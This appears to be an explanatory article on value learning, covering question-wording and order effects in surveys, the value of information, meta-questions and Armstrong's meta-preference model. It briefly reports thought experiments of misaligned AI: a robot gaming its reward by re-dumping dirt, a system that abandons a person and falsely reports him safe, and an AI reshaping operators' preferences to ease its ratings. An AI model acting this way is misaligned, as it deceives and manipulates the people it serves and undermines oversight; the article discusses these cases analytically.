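# Asking an AI to ask well: meta-questions and the phrasing of queries in value learning

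## Why an AI would need to ask people what they value

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which designers have a system find out what people value, rather than writing down its goal in advance. The system starts out uncertain about the goal and can gather evidence by watching what people do, working alongside them, or asking them. Asking is easy for small things, but people's answers depend partly on how a question is worded and even on which question came before it. An AI that learns by asking may therefore reach different conclusions about the same person depending on its choice of words. Work on this problem belongs mostly to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

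### Goals written down in advance

King Midas in effect wrote down his goal when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with a textbook example from robotics, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

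Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such cases have a more general cause than carelessness. He considers a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged to be flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then having an intelligent machine do whatever leads to the most recognised happiness. The most efficient way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. The goal counts happy-looking, human-shaped things but doesn't specify their size or moral worth, so the machine will let both go to any extreme that raises the count. Patches don't help much, because the machine is still maximising the same count. If the designers require real humans, it can drug them, and if they forbid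 drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

Designers also can't be sure that they have thought of every route. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, which nobody had considered.

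A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary products. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that people asked what they want from a self-driving car tend to say "collision avoidance". A car that pursues only safety drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. This example is also evidence against asking, since the incomplete goal came from someone's answer.

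Soares accepts that a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also work out what its designers meant, but argues that it could still have no motive to act on their intention unless they built that motive in. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it promotes reproduction, yet they use contraceptives.

### Learning the goal from behaviour

In computer vision, it is nearly impossible to write a formal rule that picks out cats in a video, so programmers train a system on examples. Value learning takes the same indirect approach to goals. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a version that Nick Bostrom adapted from Daniel Dewey. The system holds a range of candidate utility functions, each of which scores every possible world. It assigns each candidate a probability of being correct, say 3% for one and 17% for another, acts on the weighted average, and adjusts the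 weights as evidence comes in.

A system that learns people's values needs a standard for whether its beliefs about them are correct. In Bostrom's illustration, the system's goal is to realise whatever values he has described in an envelope. That goal stays the same while the system's beliefs about the envelope's contents change. Until it knows more, the system would probably be cautious, because most things he might have written would rule out harming people. The illustration relies heavily on the envelope, which gives the system a fixed answer to learn. Real people have no such finished description of their values, and this causes much of the difficulty with wording discussed later.

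In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system has a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. If a woman makes coffee every morning, the algorithm infers that she finds coffee rewarding.

Taken naively, this produces a robot that tries to drink coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard that as easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They see a more serious problem in the assumption that the person acts optimally for her own purposes while the robot watches. Watching her make one cup efficiently doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wanted the robot to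 learn would explain things and point, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. The standard framework doesn't include this kind of teaching or asking.

Behaviour can also mislead. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. An operator who trusts the report may well seem happier in the second case. A person's mistakes can also look just like preferences. Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake or may be failing to keep to a diet. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that when an agent's rationality is unknown, no amount of observation, in any number of environments, can resolve this ambiguity.

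How much people's mistakes matter depends on how ambitious the goal is. If a robot only has to copy what people do, it can copy their mistakes too. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) concerns a utility function that captures what people care about well enough for an AI to outperform them by their own standards. To do that, the AI needs some way to distinguish people's mistakes from their values.

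### A task in which only the human knows the goal

An assistance game lets the person teach the AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, describes it as a game with two players, a human and an AI, who share one goal. The human knows the goal, and the AI has to learn it by interacting with the human. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the simplest kind of assistance game. In its formal version, the human observes a parameter θ that fixes the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, s. The human takes action a<sup>H</sup>, the robot takes action a<sup>R</sup>, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ). Because their rewards are identical, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone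 having to program either aim.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her overall whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

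They also tested the idea in simulation, on a grid where a robot had to learn which places were rewarding from a single demonstrated path. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward when the path was chosen to be instructive than when it was chosen to be optimal. The "human" was an algorithm, so this is evidence about the game and only indirectly about people. A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and the loss was smallest at an intermediate value. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later exponentially reduced the computation needed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and found the same teaching behaviour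 in larger problems.

The weak point is the assumption that the human knows θ. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that people say one thing and do another, and that the design gives the AI no way to decide which to believe. Hadfield-Menell himself told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that cognitive limits restrict how much people can convey about what they want.

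Still, the framework allows direct questions, since asking a question is an action the robot can take. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a related, practical research programme in which a system learns a reward function from its user's feedback and then trains on that function. Each request for feedback is in effect a short question about what the user wants.

### Ambiguous data and consulting the operators

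Soares gives a different reason for asking questions, using an old parable about tanks. Someone trains a classifier to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It does very well, even on held-out pictures from the same batch, but fails on new ones. The photographer had taken the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so brightness separated the original pictures as well as the presence of a tank did, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

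Now suppose the training data consist of real happy people, rated high, and real pointless suffering, rated low. "Human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable" fits these data as well as anything the trainers had in mind, and it would lead to the animatronics again. The trainers probably wouldn't think to include a smiling puppet with a low rating. Soares concludes that a safe learner must be able to notice dimensions that might matter but that its data give no information about, and then ask its operators about them. Taylor and colleagues (2016) include a closely related problem, building systems that detect and report cases the training data leave open, among the eight topics in their research agenda.

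An AI that notices gaps in its data must also choose which ones to ask about, because the data leave nearly everything unspecified. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether the happy people need to have brains only long after the operators have lost interest. A human would find it obvious that the question about brains should have come first. An AI with a good enough model of people might already contain the information needed to recognize this. Soares considers designs that would draw on such a model, but he thinks it is hard to make them use it in exactly the right way.

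He also gives a warning that applies to any design in which an AI asks people what they value. If the AI's ratings depend on what its operators prefer, it may do well by those ratings if it changes the operators so that their preferences are easier to satisfy. One can't simply forbid it to influence them, because any query affects the person who answers it in some way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a related danger. A value learner already has some values while it is learning others, and the values it has may affect how willing it is to learn or how it asks.

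### What an answer is worth

An agent can rank questions by their value of information, a measure from decision theory of how much better it expects to do if it learns the answer before acting. Suppose an AI can carry out option A or option B for someone who values exactly one of them. The option she values is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that she values A. If it acts without asking, it should choose A, for an expected value of 6.

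If the AI asks first and her answer is perfectly reliable, it always picks the right option and gets 10, so the question is worth 4. If her answer is right 80% of the time, whichever option she values, the AI should still do as she says. She values A and says so in 48% of cases, and values B and says so in another 32%, so the AI gets 8 on average and the question is worth 2.

At 60% reliability the gain disappears. When she answers "A", the AI picks A, as it would have done anyway. When she answers "B", her answer and the AI's earlier opinion cancel out, leaving A and B equally likely to be right. Following her answer therefore yields 6, the same as ignoring it. The answer gives the AI some information about her, but none that improves the decision, so the AI should not ask if the question takes any of her time or patience.

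These calculations treat the answer's reliability as fixed, but in practice it depends partly on how the question is worded. A rewording that raised reliability from 60% to 80% would increase the AI's expected value by 2, a third of the 6 it could get without asking. Misjudging reliability can also leave the AI worse off than not asking. If it follows answers that it believes are 80% reliable but that are no better than a coin toss, its expected value is only 5.

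The word "reliable" also assumes that there is already a fact about what she values for her answer to match. She may never have thought about A and B, or she may give an answer today that she would take back after learning more. One proposal is that the AI should also ask people which questions to ask them, in what words, and when. It should then phrase its questions so that the answers come as close as possible to what those people would want with better information and more time to reflect.

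## Answers that change with the question

In his essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Stuart Armstrong describes a survey, which he dates to 1950, where the order of two questions changed Americans' answers. When pollsters first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36% said yes, and 66% then said American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When pollsters asked about the American journalists first, 90% said yes, and 73% then said yes for the communist journalists.

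Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, survey researchers at the University of Michigan, later ran the same kind of experiment with questions about Russian and American reporters. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) analysed their results from national surveys between 1976 and 1980. The later percentages in this table are calculated from Smith's counts of respondents.

| Share who would allow | Question came first | Question came second |
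|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists in the US, 1950 | 36% | 73% |
| American journalists in the USSR, 1950 | 90% | 66% |
| Russian reporters in the US, 1976–80 | 57% | 76% |
| American reporters in the USSR, 1976–80 | 83% | 66% |

Question order still affected answers in the later surveys, but its effect on support for admitting Russian reporters was only about half as large as before. Americans had become much more willing to admit them when that question came first, but support was close to its old level when it came second.

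In either order, about nine in ten people gave the same answer to both questions. When the question about Russian reporters came first, 57% would admit both sides' reporters and 33% neither. When the one about American reporters came first, 74% would admit both and 14% neither. Very few people in either group wanted access for their own reporters while refusing it to the other side's. Most people seem to have wanted to treat the two countries alike. The order influenced whether they admitted both or neither, because it's hard to refuse Russian reporters just after saying that Russia should admit American ones.

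Smith found a similar pattern in a 1982 question about compulsory national service. When asked about young men first, 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured it for young men, but only 33.1% did when asked about young women first. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) reports a test of two classic order effects, one due to this norm of evenhandedness, on 25,640 people in 12 countries. Both effects appeared in the countries that met the theory's conditions, and neither depended on respondents' education.

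Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that many experiments found that the order of questions had no effect on the answers, even when the questions were on closely related subjects, and that nobody could yet predict when it would have one.

### Noise, bias and underdefined preferences

Suppose an AI asks a woman about foreign reporters in two different contexts, and she says no in one and yes in the other. She may have a settled preference and have made a random slip, such as mishearing or not paying attention, which is noise. One of the contexts may instead have pushed her away from a settled preference in a predictable direction, which is a bias. Or she may have had no settled view until the question prompted her to form one, in which case her preference was underdefined.

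Let *u* be the strength of her preference, *w* the wording and context of the question, and ε a random error that averages zero. With noise alone, her answer is *u* + ε. With bias as well, it is *u* + *b*(*w*) + ε, where *b*(*w*) is the shift caused by *w*. If her preference is underdefined, there is no *u* for the AI to find, and her answer is *f*(*w*) + ε.

No set of answers can distinguish a bias from an underdefined preference. For any value of *u*, setting *b*(*w*) equal to *f*(*w*) − *u* makes the two formulas predict the same answers. To call a shift in her answers a bias, the AI needs a reason for its choice of *u* that doesn't come from the answers.

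Another possibility to rule out is that she took the two questions to mean different things. In one British experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 34% of people said driving standards had fallen. The figure dropped to 27% when a question about young drivers came first, perhaps because some people then assumed the general question was about other drivers. If so, their opinions hadn't changed, and an AI that averaged the answers would be mixing replies to two different questions.

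### How far noise goes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and criticises Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy choice in machine learning. In this model, a person picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the value she expects from it and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. She chooses at random when β is zero and comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows. When β is positive but finite, she makes most of her mistakes between options that are nearly equal in value, so she loses little value by them.

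If noise were the whole problem, an AI could ask again and take the majority. Three answers that are each 80% reliable have a correct majority about 90% of the time, provided that the mistakes are independent. (People remember what they said a minute ago, so in practice they often won't be.)

Noise can't account for the 1950 figures, however. Suppose that a fraction *q* of Americans had a settled preference for admitting communist journalists, and that everyone misreported their preference with the same probability *m*, below one half. The expected share saying yes would be *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*m*, which is always on the same side of 50% as *q*. Extra noise in one of the orders would move the result closer to 50% but never past it, so no single *q* gives 36% in one order and 73% in the other. A single *q* could fit both figures if opponents of the journalists misreported more often than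 supporters, but the errors would then favour one answer, which is a bias.

Random error also shouldn't recur in the same form years later, but Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found that two question-form effects from 1974 generally reappeared in 1982. Schuman and Presser (2006), in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, archived data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

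### Bias, and what it takes to correct it

Biases are clearest in questions that have a right answer. In a telephone experiment, interviewers asked about family income through a series of yes-or-no questions. Some began by asking whether it was more than $5,000 and worked upwards until the person said no. Others began at $25,000 and worked downwards until the person said yes. In the ascending version, 37.5% of people reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the descending version. The order of the questions doesn't change what a family earns, so at least one version produced many wrong answers. An AI with access to some pay records could measure the error and correct for it.

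Kalton and Schuman, who report this experiment, point out that factual questions, unlike opinion questions, have "individual true values", which can at least in theory be checked against another source. Researchers who study opinion questions usually give different versions of a question to comparable groups. This shows whether the wording matters but usually can't show which version is best.

Sometimes the direction of a bias is fairly clear even without outside records. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% did. They asked others about the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. The percentages should have matched, so some people were probably agreeing with whatever they heard. One could ask both versions and take the midpoint,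 about 51%, but that is right only if this tendency raises agreement with both statements equally, and we can't tell from the answers whether it does.

An AI could work from a list of known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the list may leave out important ones. It could also try to learn each person's biases and preferences together, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed, as discussed in the previous section, that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

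### Preferences that form during the question

People will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have heard of, and 30% offered a view. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. So at least two thirds of the original opinions were given only because the question offered no easy way to decline. An AI that never offers this option will collect many preferences of this kind and be unable to recognise them.

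*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on a view in decision research, associated with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, that people often form their preferences on the spot rather than consulting a stable internal ranking. Part of the evidence is that people's apparent preferences vary with whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If people were consulting a stable ranking, all three methods should give the same order, apart from occasional mistakes.

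Kanwal and Tran also describe research showing that after people choose, they tend to value the chosen option more than before and the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. So asking someone to choose may leave her with a preference she didn't have before. If the AI asks again a week later and gets the same answer, that consistency may not be good evidence that she had a settled preference all along, because the AI's first question may have created it.

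If this account is right, order should matter most to people with weak opinions. Smith found some support for this in a survey that measured confidence in major companies. Some respondents first heard six statements expressing alienation, such as "What you think doesn't count very much anymore." Among people who agreed with exactly three of the six, 33% had a great deal of confidence in companies when asked about them first, but only 10% did when asked after the statements. This was the largest drop in any group. Among people who agreed with none of the statements, confidence rose from 40% to 51.5%. Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no fixed attitude and were answering more or less at random. He found little to confirm this, and called the explanation plausible but unproven.

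Armstrong gives a similar account of the journalists survey. He supposes that some Americans had firm views about press freedom or national security, but that most had milder versions of both, and that the first question brought one of them to mind more strongly than the other. "Most" is his guess. Support for communist journalists differed by 37 points between the two orders, which shows only that at least 37% of people had an answer that depended on the order. The true share could be much higher, because some people may have moved in the opposite direction and cancelled others out, as some of Smith's respondents did.

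An underdefined preference about reporters can rest on fairly firm values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that AI systems should model this process. On that view, an AI could learn something stable about a person by asking what she thinks matters in the case, even though her yes or no depends on the order of the questions. It would still need to know how she weighs press freedom against security, and she may never have decided.

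### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

The format of a question directly affects the training of language models. To collect judgements of a model's answers, developers often ask people either to rate each answer by itself or to pick the better of two.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and direct comparisons gave the same preferences between answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared two answers to the same instruction and either picked one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. These disagreed with the direct comparisons in 59% of 500 cases for human annotators and 58% of 42,000 cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks.

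Most of the mismatches in the human data were cases in which one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of comparisons. But in many comparisons at least one format produced a tie, which ruled out a reversal. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with format. When four people compared the same answers, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The mismatches were also more common when the two answers were close in quality, as the noise explanation predicts. But the annotators' explanations suggest that format mattered too. In one case, the people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating answers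 one at a time marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. Random slips wouldn't make the same feature help an answer in one format and hurt it in the other.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether this affected the finished system. They trained one reward model, a program that scores answers, on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and human judges compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. When the judges chose directly between answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When the judges rated answers singly, the ratings version gained 5 points over plain Alpaca and the rankings version gained 4.3, nearly a tie. Training on rankings would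 therefore look clearly better to a developer who tested only with direct choices, but not to one who tested only with ratings.

These models are several generations old, so their win rates are mainly of historical interest. The finding about human annotators should stay relevant longer, though 500 comparisons is a small sample. The finding also means an AI can't safely test a way of asking by using it again, since the second attempt may have the same flaw.

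### Whether there is a "true" answer to look for

Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what people's "real" values are when their answers depend on question order. He compares this to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. A commenter replied that the World Cup question seemed perfectly straightforward and linked to the result of the final, but Armstrong was presumably thinking of the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand earlier in the tournament. Once someone knows about the handball and who was awarded the trophy, there is no further fact for "really" to refer to.

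An obvious reply is that people do make mistakes about what they want. Some misunderstand the question. When researchers asked television viewers what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes, only 1 of 246 knew how to work out a proportion. Others are inconsistent by their own standards. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived, but not when they heard the same results in terms of deaths. If 90 of every 100 patients survive a treatment, 10 die. A woman who accepts the treatment under one description and refuses it under the other will probably agree, once she sees that they are equivalent, that one of her answers has to change.

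So Armstrong's claim is too strong if it covers every answer that changes with the wording. An AI should explain the question properly and point out contradictions before it concludes that there is nothing to find. Even in the medical case, the contradiction shows only that one answer is wrong, not which one. The woman might decide that talk of death had frightened her into refusing a good treatment, or that talk of survival had made her forget the risk.

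His claim seems much more plausible in the journalist example. Admitting both countries' reporters and admitting neither are both consistent positions, so a person whose choice between them depends on the order of the questions hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything or contradicted herself.

Whether we count only people's first answers or only their second as the true ones, we don't get a view that many people seem to have held. One reason to count only second answers is that people have thought about the subject for longer. For 1950, this gives 73% support for access for communist journalists and 66% for American ones, but it is hard to believe that Americans at the start of the Cold War were keener on access for communist reporters than for their own. First answers give 36% and 90%, which would mean that a majority wanted access for their own side alone. In the later surveys, when people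 answered both questions, only about 9% took that position.

How an AI should respond depends on which explanation applies. If the answers vary because of noise, it should collect more of them. If they are biased, it should correct for the bias or ask a better question, and it needs some independent reason to think the new answer is closer to what the person wants. Asking in several ways helps the AI tell which problem it has. Kalton and Schuman recommend that survey researchers cover any important subject with several questions that differ in form, wording and context. If a person's answers agree, she probably has a settled view. If they don't, and she has understood the questions and sees no contradiction, more questions of the same kind won't uncover a hidden answer.

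The AI may still have to act, so it needs some way to settle what she hasn't. If it can choose the order of its questions, it can partly choose the answer. Armstrong argues that there will be several safe ways to resolve underdefined values and that choosing between them is itself a value judgement. He gives the example of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He answers with another question, "do you want it to?", and adds that people will probably decide this while sober.

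## Questions about how to ask, and preferences about preferences

An object-level question is about what a person wants, such as whether she prefers option A or option B. A meta-question is about how to find out what she wants, such as whether she wants her drunken behaviour to count as evidence of her values. Other meta-questions are about which questions to ask her, how to word them, when to ask them, or which of two conflicting answers to follow.

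### Kinds of meta-question

An AI can't ask about everything, so it may need to ask what to ask about. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that asks "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually pointless, but it matters a great deal if there is a cat between the machine and the wall. The owner could say in advance that she wants to be asked about anything that might hurt an animal, but not about furniture. Soares's imaginary system, which spent its first weeks asking about wind and elevation, could also have asked its operators what mattered most, though this would have helped only if they had remembered to mention brains.

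Other meta-questions are about wording. Before an AI tells a woman how well a treatment works, it can ask whether she wants to hear the number of survivors, the number of deaths, or both. It can also ask whether she wants to see the questions about foreign reporters in both countries before answering either.

Timing matters because people want different things in different states. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists several cases that are hard to describe as a true preference plus noise. Addicts may want to stay addicted, but if they had never become addicted, they might have wanted never to start. Young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Most people who survive a suicide attempt never make another. An AI could ask someone which state of mind it should consult, but her answer may depend on her state of mind at the time. Armstrong predicts that people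 will settle the question about drunkenness while sober. That seems right, and few people would object to the sober self deciding. It is much less clear whether someone of 25 should decide how much her wishes at 80 will count.

Sometimes the AI has conflicting evidence about what a person wants. For example, a woman says she wants to stop smoking, then buys cigarettes the next morning. The AI can ask her whether it should go by what she said or what she did.

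These questions are ambiguous. "Which wording should I use?" may ask her to predict which wording will bring out what she already wants, or to decide which wording she authorises the AI to rely on. She can be wrong about the prediction, and other people may know better. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), expect different ways of asking to interact differently with people's biases and to produce better or worse answers. Researchers can test this by experiment, at least where they can check the answers independently. But whether her drunken wishes should count is a decision for her, and experiments can't settle it.

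In practice, developers usually answer the meta-questions themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) varied only the question that people answered when they compared two paths, to steer their answers towards one of two mathematical models of preference. The researchers proposed several wordings and chose among them by ranked-choice vote. The winners were "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This was a sensible way to make answers fit a model, but it gave the respondents no say in which question came closer to what they cared about.

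*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a system that comes closer to asking meta-questions. It instructs a language model to find out how a user wants information presented, such as how much detail or technical vocabulary she would like, before anyone helps her with her task. The model asks about the answers she wants from the AI, but not about how she wants to be questioned. The instructions set the format in advance as one short question at a time, with options such as a scale from 1 to 5. If the user has no strong preference on some point, the model leaves it out of her profile, which helps avoid recording opinions she doesn't hold. But the instructions don't include finding out whether she would rather explain what she wants in her own words than use the scales.

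### Where the proposal came from

The idea that people should have a say in how an AI interprets their wishes is older than the proposal to ask them about it. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Charlie Steiner's essay *New year, new research agenda post* quotes the proposal's final clauses, which call for people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The method itself therefore depends on what people want, but the clauses don't specify how the AI would find that out.

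By 2016, Armstrong was worried about an AI that could get either of two answers from a person by changing how it asked. He wanted the AI to recognise that the person was being irrational and to find "correct meta-rational principles" for deciding how to ask. He suggested that learning such principles early might help, but didn't say whom the AI should learn them from.

Rohin Shah gave a more direct answer in an online exchange with Armstrong in 2021. Armstrong had asked what an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, and either would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah replied that, like a well-motivated personal assistant, it should describe the two possibilities, give true and useful information about their consequences, and ask. If the AI could predict all of the person's responses and saw that her final answer depended on the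 order of its questions, it should ask how she would like it to get information from her and help her reflect. If that didn't settle the matter, it could choose at random or take an average. If there was no time to ask, it should make its best guess.

Armstrong restated and extended the idea in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* He wants the AI to ask people when an issue is important to them, and to ask in the way that best draws out their genuine preferences. When there are key ambiguities in what they want or would probably come to want, it should move to meta-questions, phrased so that the answers approximate what some idealised version of the person would say.

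The last requirement goes well beyond Shah's suggestion, in which the assistant asks a person how she wants to be asked and more or less accepts her answer. Armstrong expects that answer to depend on wording too, so he wants the AI to aim for a particular kind of answer. He doubts that an AI could do this without already knowing a lot about human values, while Shah thinks it could manage much as a helpful person does.

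Armstrong also considers a simple rule, under which the AI moves to meta-questions once it can get the person to answer in whatever way it likes. But a very capable AI might be able to do that from the start and for every question, so it would discuss method with her before each six-centimetre movement. The rule should depend at least partly on how much she cares about the outcome, rather than only on the AI's power over her.

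### What a meta-question is worth

The numerical example in the first section can show when a meta-question is worth asking. In that example, the right choice between options A and B was worth 10. The AI could expect 6 if it acted without asking, 8 if it first got an answer that was 80% reliable, and still 6 if the answer was 60% reliable.

Now suppose the AI has two wordings for its question. One gets answers that are 80% reliable and the other 60%, but the AI doesn't know which is which and can ask the question only once. If it picks a wording at random, it can expect 8 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 7. If it first asks her which wording is better, and she always picks the better one, it can expect 8, so the meta-question is worth 1. If she picks correctly 75% of the time, the AI can expect 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5, so the meta-question is worth 0.5. If her choice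 is no better than a coin toss, the AI can again expect only 7 and has wasted her time.

In general, let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the reliabilities of the better and worse wordings, and let *m* be the probability that she picks the better one. As long as the AI would do well to follow her object-level answer in either wording, the meta-question is worth

10(*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*m* − ½).

The meta-question therefore helps little if the wordings are about equally good, however well she knows herself, or if one is much better but she can't tell which. Trusting a bad meta-answer does harm. If people tend to favour the more flattering wording, and so pick the better wording only 40% of the time, an AI that believes them can expect only 6.8.

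The AI might do nearly as well by asking the object-level question twice, once in each wording, if she has the patience. Suppose the two answers go wrong independently. Then both are right 48% of the time and both are wrong 8% of the time, so the AI should follow them when they agree. They disagree the other 44% of the time. Because the AI doesn't know which wording is better, it learns nothing from a disagreement and falls back on its original opinion, which is right 60% of the time. Overall, it chooses correctly with probability 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.6, or 74.4%.

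| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 6 |
| Asks once, in a random wording | 7 |
| Asks in both wordings | 7.44 |
| Asks which wording is better (right 75% of the time), then asks once | 7.5 |
| Asks which wording is better (always right), then asks once | 8 |

So the meta-question beats a second object-level question only if she picks the better wording more than 72% of the time. The AI can also combine the two methods by asking the object-level question in both wordings and asking the meta-question only when her answers conflict. If she picks the better wording as often as before, the result is again 7.5 or 8. She gets the meta-question less than half the time, and when she does, she has two answers to compare, which may help her judge. The drawback is that she always has to answer the object-level question twice.

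A meta-question looks better if the AI can use the answer many times. If the user chooses a format for the next thousand questions, and her choice is right 75% of the time, one meta-question yields an expected gain of half a point on each of them. But a wrong choice also affects every question that follows, so the AI should check from time to time that the format still suits her.

All this assumes that she already has a settled preference that her answers could match. If she has never weighed press freedom against national security, neither wording can be reliable, but her reply to a meta-question can still be useful. If she says the order of the questions shouldn't matter and that she wants to treat both countries alike, the AI has learned something about how she wants to make up her mind.

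### Armstrong's model of meta-preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or about how one decides. For example, someone may wish she weren't prejudiced, or that she didn't put off her work. *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI explicitly model such wishes and want to follow them.

The model starts with revealed preferences, the ones that a person's behaviour suggests. Armstrong would have the AI take these from data it can't influence, perhaps her behaviour over the past year, so that it estimates what her reward function was rather than what it is now. The AI then adds a correction. If *P* stands for her revealed preferences and *B* for the bias term, the reward function that the AI should act on is

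*R* = *P* + *B*.

The bias term comes entirely from her higher-order preferences, so something counts as a bias only if she agrees at some level that it is one. Suppose that a smoker's behaviour suggests a cigarette is worth 3 to her, compared with not smoking. She regards her craving as an addiction that shouldn't count, and the AI estimates that the craving contributes 5. Then *B* is −5 and *R* is −2, so the AI should help her to stop. If she had thought about her craving and were content with it, *B* would be zero and the AI should treat her as someone who likes smoking, even if her doctor disapproved. The AI can use a textbook list of biases to find things to ask her about, but she decides what counts as a bias in her case.

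This offers a way round the problem that an AI can't tell biases from preferences by behaviour alone. Armstrong openly adds the assumption that her endorsement settles which is which. Some of the difficulty remains, since the AI still has to work out from her words and behaviour what she endorses, and Armstrong assumes that she has only "noisy knowledge" of her own meta-preferences.

He divides meta-preferences into two rough groups. Unendorsed factors are influences on her decisions she would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. Decision desiderata are properties she wants her decisions to have but that they lack, such as consistency over short periods. The boundary isn't sharp. If she plans on Monday to work on Tuesday and then doesn't, one can say either that her decisions lack consistency or that the passing of a day is an unendorsed factor in them.

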